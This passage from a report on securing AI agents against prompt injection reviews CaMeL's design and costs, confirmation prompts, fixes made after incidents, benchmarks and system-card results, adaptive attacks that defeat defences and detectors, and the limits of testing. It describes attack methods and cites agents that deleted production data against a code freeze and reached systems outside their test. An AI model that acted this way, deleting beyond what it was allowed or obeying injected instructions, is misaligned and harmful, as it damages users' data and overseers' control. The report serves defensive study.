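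5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

Instructions planted in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before anything opened the email and, as *SPA* (2026) points out, never sees the values the program produces. The instructions could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had no defence against this substitution, which CaMeL's tags and policy are meant to catch.

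### What the separation costs

CaMeL's designers claimed to have effectively solved the problem on AgentDojo, the benchmark with 629 attack cases mentioned earlier. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) says CaMeL completed 67% of the benchmark's tasks, but its reference for that figure leads to an unrelated paper, so the figure needs some caution.

Other groups have since tested CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks that contained no attack. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let a few attacks through. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their set-up, which may have caused it to fail some tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that it completed half as many with its policy checks switched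 on. They also propose a competing design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also reports a substantial drop in performance, so the drop is real, though its size varies between studies.

Much of the loss comes from planning before the agent has read anything. *Twin Agent* (2026) explains that such a plan cannot use what the agent later finds out. For example, an assistant asked to deal with a letter from the landlord cannot make a complete plan in advance, because the necessary steps depend on the letter's contents.

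The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for everything the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. Plans grew to 213 lines of code, from about 52 on AgentDojo. The researchers, two of whom also worked on CaMeL, say the agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts at each task. On the first attempt, the agent completed 31 of the 109 tasks used for that figure, or 28%.

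CaMeL also does not stop some attacks. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it, which took it to the attacker's site. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the attacker did not have to add one. Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tags data. For example, a program might start with a public note reading "rich" and change it only if a customer's secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that line, and CaMeL never marks the note as secret. An email sent only to customers whose note still reads "rich" would then reveal that their balances are high.

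Even so, with CaMeL, no wording in an email can add a line to a program that already exists, whereas an attacker who tries 50 wordings on a trained model may find one that works. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences on five models and found that most either were insecure or made the agent much less useful. The exceptions tended to restrict what the agent could do.

### Asking the user to confirm

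In theory, confirmation prompts don't reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete, because it keeps all its abilities. But users click through them, as Willison predicted. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this problem, which it calls user fatigue, because CaMeL also prompts the user when a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action. CaMeL does this only when untrusted data is about to affect a sensitive action, so each prompt is more likely to deserve attention.

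Tallam and Miller would reduce the number of approval requests further. They would let an agent read a calendar freely, require a light confirmation for moving a file, and require stronger approval for payments or outgoing mail. This seems sensible, but they have not tested it with users. Neither they nor Willison measured how often people approve an agent's actions without reading them. Invariant says that many users choose "Always Allow" but does not give a rate.

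A careful user can still approve the wrong thing if the product is vague about what the approval covers. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyses an agent that asks Alice to approve each reply before sending it. In one version, her approval unlocks the sending tool for one use. A malicious email can then make the agent send Alice's private data after she has approved the reply but before it goes out. Sending the data uses up the approval, so the software blocks her real reply. In the other version, Alice approves the exact message, and the software refuses anything different. Dongol proves that the attacker then gains nothing extra from the content of the agent's messages, although someone who could time them precisely might learn whether the private data matched the reply.

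Dongol also proves that, under stated assumptions, an agent is safe from such leaks if the software removes every tool an injection could use, and does so before the agent first reads untrusted text. This requires no attention from Alice, but it also prevents the agent from sending her reply.

### Where companies made the repairs

The table lists the known changes companies made after nine of the failures described earlier. "Infrastructure" here means the databases and outside services that a harness calls.

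| Failure | Known repair | Part changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's image leak | Images load only from a few Microsoft domains | Harness |
| Email theft through Zapier's plugin | Zapier requires users to log in and confirm | Infrastructure |
| SpAIware | ChatGPT's Mac app no longer leaks messages through images | Harness |
| EchoLeak | Copilot reportedly strips footnote-style links and images from outside content | Harness |
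| Comet and the Reddit comment | Several fixes, which Brave does not describe | Unknown |
| Resignation letter in Atlas | Retrained model and stronger safeguards | Model and harness |
| Claude's Chrome extension | Stricter list of trusted addresses; Arkose Labs fixed its software | Harness and infrastructure |
| Replit's deletion | Separate databases, better rollback, planning mode | Harness and infrastructure |
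| PocketOS's deletion | Railway's API waits 48 hours | Infrastructure |

Only the Atlas repair is known to have changed the model. The table probably undercounts such changes, because developers often retrain their models and rarely link the training to a particular incident.

In the other cases, the fact that a company repaired the product does not show that the product was at fault. SpAIware worked only if the model, the memory feature and the Mac app all failed together, so a change to any one of them could have stopped the leak. OpenAI changed the app, which was probably the quickest to change, and left the model's weakness in place. Companies can also repair only what they control. Zapier could not retrain ChatGPT, so it added a confirmation step.

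Retraining the model would not show that the product is safe. Even if Atlas's agent now ignores the email that led to the resignation letter, it can still send mail in the user's name, and a better-worded email might get it to do so.

A more useful test is to imagine replacing either the model or the product with a perfect version. Koi's attack on Claude's extension would have worked even on a perfect model, because the prompt arrived as the user's own, so that failure belonged to the product. The failure was mostly the model's when a web page made Bing Chat call the New York Times untrustworthy. The harm was in the text of the answer, so no limit on tools or links would have prevented it, and neither would CaMeL, since a quarantined model can still write a false summary. The thefts of mail and files fall between these two cases, because either a perfect model or a perfect product would have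 prevented them. Nobody has a perfect model, but before launching Copilot, Microsoft could have stopped it from loading outside images.

### Deletions need a different remedy

None of these defenses would have reliably saved the data at SaaStr or PocketOS. The benchmarks for instruction ranking test whether a model follows a higher-ranked rule when a lower-ranked message contradicts it. No lower-ranked message contradicted Lemkin's freeze, and the agent broke it anyway. CaMeL's tags would not have marked anything in the PocketOS deletion as data from an outside party. A plan fixed in advance might have helped by luck, because the agent decided to delete the volume only after a login failed, but an agent allowed to write a new plan after an error could make the same decision.

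*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a remedy that does not depend on the model's judgement. In the design it studies, the agent only drafts actions. A policy gate receives each draft as a named operation on a named target, so it does not need to determine what a line of code would do. A separate program carries out the approved actions, and an auditor reviews the record later. As in Dongol's safer version, each approval covers one exact command and can be used only once.

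At PocketOS, the gate would have received a request to delete a particular volume, and a rule or a person could have refused it. But the gate would have protected PocketOS only if Crane had also kept his Railway token where the agent could not read it.

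## Does testing the whole product find these failures?

To find out whether a stray token would let an agent bypass an approval gate, a tester has to run the agent, the gate and the token together. Since 2024, researchers and developers have run many more tests with tools attached, both in simulations and on products.

### Simulated workplaces with planted attacks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in four simulated workplaces: an office with mail, a calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. Their 74 tools are ordinary functions that read and change invented data. The agent receives a user's task, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The researchers have planted an instruction with a different aim, such as sending the user's money to an attacker, in the material the agent has to read.

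Within each workplace, the researchers paired every user task with every attacker goal. The bank has 16 tasks and nine goals, which makes 144 cases. The four workplaces have 629 cases in total.

After each run, two short programs inspect the simulated data. One scores usefulness by checking whether the agent completed the user's task. The other scores security by checking whether the attacker got what they wanted. Both scores matter because an agent that did nothing would get a perfect security score. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

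In tests from 2024, no model completed as many as 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. The standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o in about 46% of cases, and about half as often when it used the wrong name for the user or the model. The rate was 92% in the Slack workspace, where attackers controlled much of what the tools returned. It was zero for a goal that required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal details. The average therefore depends heavily on which cases are included. Weaker models were often harder to attack, possibly because they failed at the attacker's task just as they failed at the user's.

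Researchers still use AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks in it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models on it to see whether models that look safer against one route of attack also look safer against another. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, according to *StepGuard* (2026). An agent cannot do well on those tasks by ignoring every instruction on a web page.

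AgentDojo tests an agent with tools, which is much closer to a product than a chat endpoint. But it does not include any company's own link filter, confirmation box or list of trusted domains, so it cannot reveal mistakes in them.

### What OpenAI measured before releasing two agents

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser by reading screenshots and moving a cursor. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes two rounds of red teaming. Staff first attacked a version with no safeguards and were told to step in before it did any real harm. OpenAI then added some safeguards and gave outside red teamers in 20 countries access, and they tried prompt injections and jailbreaks.

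OpenAI also collected 31 injection scenarios that had worked on older versions of the model. Without safeguards, the model was susceptible to 62% of them. Protective instructions lowered this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible to 23%, or about seven. OpenAI judged only one of those cases truly concerning, and a separate injection monitor caught it. OpenAI says that in a later version of Operator, this monitor checks the current screenshot and pauses the agent if it detects suspicious activity. ControlPlane, which cites the card, says that early attacks prompted OpenAI to build the monitor, and that OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% on a set of 77 attacks.

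These figures can be multiplied only if attacks that fool the model are no more likely than others to fool the monitor. On that assumption, if 23% of attacks get past the model and 1% get past the monitor, about one in 430 gets past both. But a determined attacker would look for an attack that fools both.

OpenAI also measured accidents, which most injection tests do not measure. It gave the version of Operator without safeguards 100 tasks that users were likely to request, such as shopping and managing email, and found 13 errors. Five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. Operator sent an email to the wrong person, put the wrong date on a medication reminder, ordered the wrong food and twice removed email labels in bulk. The label errors resemble the deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS on a smaller scale. A tester with only a chat endpoint could not have seen these label errors.

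OpenAI says that asking users to confirm actions reduced this risk by about 90%. If the reduction was the same for serious errors, about one task in 200 would still go seriously wrong. This estimate is rough because the test had only 100 tasks, so the true rate behind the original 5% could easily be 2% or 11%. On a separate set of 607 risky tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, but that figure doesn't measure whether users read the requests.

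ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal and connections to services such as Google Drive. On OpenAI's standard test of chat requests for disallowed content, it avoided unsafe replies at least 98.8% of the time in every category. It did much worse on some of the injection tests in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025):

| Attack on the browser | ChatGPT agent resisted | Operator with the o3 model resisted |
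|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser, synthetic pages | 99.5% | Not given |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser, scenarios from red teaming | 95% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent had to fetch first | 67% | 75% |

The last test is the most similar to Invariant's attack through GitHub, in which the agent had to open private repositories before it could leak them. ChatGPT agent failed this test a third of the time, more often than the product it replaced.

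These results are for the model alone. In the product, OpenAI added monitors, confirmation requests and Watch Mode, limited the terminal's network access, and switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an injection could not steal data from it. The card does not give a success rate with these protections running, the number of cases in each test, or the number of attempts an attacker had, so readers cannot work out from it how often an attack on the finished product would succeed.

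OpenAI's staff and several security organisations attacked the product to look for injections, but OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping future attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested OpenAI's systems from May 2025 until after the agent's release. OpenAI says the institute filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and that some led to engineering fixes in the company's products.

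In eight manual tests, one of the smallest samples in the card, the agent never shared sensitive data by mistake. This is one of the card's most reassuring results, but an agent that made this mistake 31% of the time would still pass all eight tests about one time in 20.

### How a low rate grows

OpenAI's newer models have lower rates. TechRepublic reports that in August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by a model called GPT-Red. Attacks placed in emails, web pages, files or tool responses succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another model in the series.

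If attempts are independent, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k for k attempts, gives these chances of at least one success:

| Attack | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, Sol | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Indirect, Luna | 2.94% | 25.8% | 94.9% |
| Indirect, Sol | 3.77% | 31.9% | 97.9% |

Luna's lower rate would matter against someone who sends one email, but hardly at all against someone who sends 100. Direct attacks, the kind a tester can make through a chat endpoint, would still mostly fail.

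The formula can overstate how much repeated attempts help an attacker. If an attack always worked on Sol in 3.77% of scenarios and never in the rest, repeating it in the same scenario would gain the attacker nothing. The real gain is probably somewhere between nothing and what the formula predicts. For the people who attacked Guo and colleagues' retrained GPT-5 Mini, the formula predicts success on about 19% of tasks. They succeeded on 11.7%, which is still nearly 30 times the rate for one attempt.

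TechRepublic also cautions that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. That probability also depends on how many people attack and which attacks the rest of the product blocks.

### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition to attack AI agents, with $171,800 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Automated judges scored the attacks, and human experts heard appeals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models.

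The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a forbidden outcome. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. In one scenario, the agent was a shopping assistant that knew the user was 14, and the attacker, acting as the user, tried to make it buy a gun. In others, the attacker hid instructions in outside data that the agent would read, such as a log file.

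The organisers report success rates for both kinds of attack, as a share of user sessions:

| Forbidden outcome | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |

The gap is widest for actions, where indirect attacks succeeded almost nine times as often as direct ones. A red team that only typed messages to these agents would have judged them much safer than they were. Participants chose which attacks to try, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but the difference is large and appears in all three rows.

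The success rate also depends on the denominator. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.4% of the total, but the overall rate per session was 12.7%, presumably because people tried several times in a session. AgentDojo's rates are shares of cases, and those for GPT-5.6 are shares of attempts. Comparing such figures would be little help in judging which system is safer.

Every model repeatedly broke its rules against each forbidden outcome. Claude models resisted attacks best. More capable models were not reliably more secure. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities, but attackers succeeded against them at very different rates.

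The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts did so in nearly all scenarios for most models. These rates are high partly because the organisers had kept only attacks that worked. But the attacks also worked on models that had not been in the competition, so an attacker could develop an attack on one model and use it on another. Because the tools were simulated, the competition measured how models behave as agents and did not test any company's finished product.

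### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A developer who knows the test attacks can build a defence that stops those attacks but few others. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

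The automated attacks worked in a loop. A program wrote candidate attacks, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to write better attacks. In one version, a language model suggested changes to the most promising candidates. In another, the model that wrote the attacks was trained on its successes and failures.

One defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. Another, Spotlighting, uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The adapted attacks often presented the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's own task, so reminding the model of that task did not help. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained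 to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adapted ones.

The researchers also attacked four injection detectors, beating three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. In these tests the attacking program had access to the detector's confidence in each verdict, which a criminal probably could not get. But against another defence, attacks succeeded 76% of the time without inside knowledge and 95% with it, so secrecy would have given that defence only modest protection.

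People did better still. More than 500 took part in an online competition against the defences. On a selected subset of scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The group was counted as successful if any one participant succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A company may reasonably care about the effort too. Nasr and colleagues also recommend detectors as a useful but limited way to stop unsophisticated attacks. All 12 defences they tested try to make a model resist malicious text or to detect it. None sets the agent's actions in advance as CaMeL does, so the results are no evidence against that approach.

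Some of OpenAI's tests have the weakness that Nasr and colleagues describe. The 31 scenarios for Operator were a fixed set of known attacks, so the 23% does not show how the product would perform against new attacks. The attacking model OpenAI trained for Atlas is closer to what Nasr and colleagues recommend, because it keeps revising its attacks in response to the agent's behaviour. OpenAI says this model can lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated red teaming found simple failures such as one unwanted tool call. But OpenAI found the new kind of attack only after releasing Atlas.

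### Flaws that have nothing to do with the model

Microsoft's red team found a flaw that better injections would not have revealed, in an app that used AI to process videos. The app used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that an attacker could upload a specially made file to make the app's server send requests to internal systems that outsiders could not normally reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network.

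Another reported flaw let an eavesdropper infer the contents of private conversations with GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot. The replies were encrypted, but the lengths of their tokens were visible, and researchers used those lengths to reconstruct the text. Only a more secure way of sending the replies could fix this.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft advise starting with the harm a product could do and working backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. They use automated tools to run attacks at scale and estimate how often a failure occurs, but people decide which risks matter. They consider benchmarks useful for comparing models but poor at finding new kinds of harm. Their paper contains case studies but no detection rate, so it doesn't show how many flaws Microsoft's team missed.

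They also recommend assuming that a model given untrusted text may output anything, including any private data in its input. A tester could apply this by replacing the model with a script that outputs the worst tool calls and links she can think of, then watching what the harness allows. She would not need to find the wording that fools the model or wait for a rare mistake. For Copilot, such a test could have included an image written in Markdown's footnote form, which the link filter missed.

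The last of Microsoft's eight lessons is that the work of securing an AI system is never finished. Bullwinkel and colleagues favour repeated rounds of attacking the system and fixing it, because a fix can introduce a new risk. They hope that prompt injection will be largely contained, as engineers have done with the buffer overflow, a type of memory bug that was widespread in the early 2000s and still hasn't been eliminated.

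### What the tests still miss

Operator's developer tested it for prompt injection before launch, but an outsider later found an attack that worked. Johann Rehberger paid $200 for a month's access while Operator was still a research preview. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, he demonstrated that prompt injection could make it leak a user's data. He reports no real victims.

The earlier testing was useful because it showed OpenAI that the model was susceptible, and the company responded with a monitor, confirmation requests and a limited release. But a set of known attacks and a few months of red teaming did not cover everything that one experienced person would try.

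Testers also have to guess what users will ask. OpenAI describes an attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might help. OpenAI now advises users to avoid such broad instructions because they make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the model. A test that uses only narrow requests could therefore make a product look safer than it is.

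Other companies' tools are even harder to test. Tests of Atlas alone would not show what Amazon's assistant would agree to buy, and a simulated cloud provider reproduces only the behavior the tester expects from the real one. The real provider may also change its API after the test without telling her.

A developer also cannot know what permissions each customer will grant. Cursor could test its agent with a narrow token, a broad token and no token, but only PocketOS could have tested it with the token that Crane had left in a file. Few small companies would think to run such a test, and any that did would need a copy of their systems where a deletion did no harm.

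The tests also don't cover long use. AgentDojo starts each task afresh, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection could instruct an agent to wait until a later task gives it the right tools. The clipboard attack on Atlas is also delayed. Fortune explains that the agent copies a malicious link without detecting it while using a page, and the harm comes when the user later pastes it.

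Updates can make a good test result out of date. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it said it might later reconsider three safeguards: the ban on memory, the terminal's network limits and Watch Mode. If OpenAI switched memory back on, tests from July 2025 could not show how the agent would handle an entry that an attacker had planted there.

### When a test reaches real organisations

Connecting the agent to other companies' systems can reveal flaws in them, but it puts people outside the test at risk. OpenAI told Operator's outside testers to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, and some built mock websites, databases and emails to attack instead. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers may have missed the worst risks because of this limit.

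In some evaluations in 2026, agents with live connections reached the systems of real organisations that were not part of the test. A sealed test would have protected those organisations, but the testers would have had to simulate the organisations' systems based on guesses about how they work.

A tester can reduce the danger without sealing everything off by using accounts and data created for the test, getting permission from the owner of each outside system, and blocking all other addresses at the network level, where the agent cannot change the rules. Telling the agent to stay within the test is not enough, because it may not follow the instruction, as happened with Lemkin's written freeze on changes to his database.
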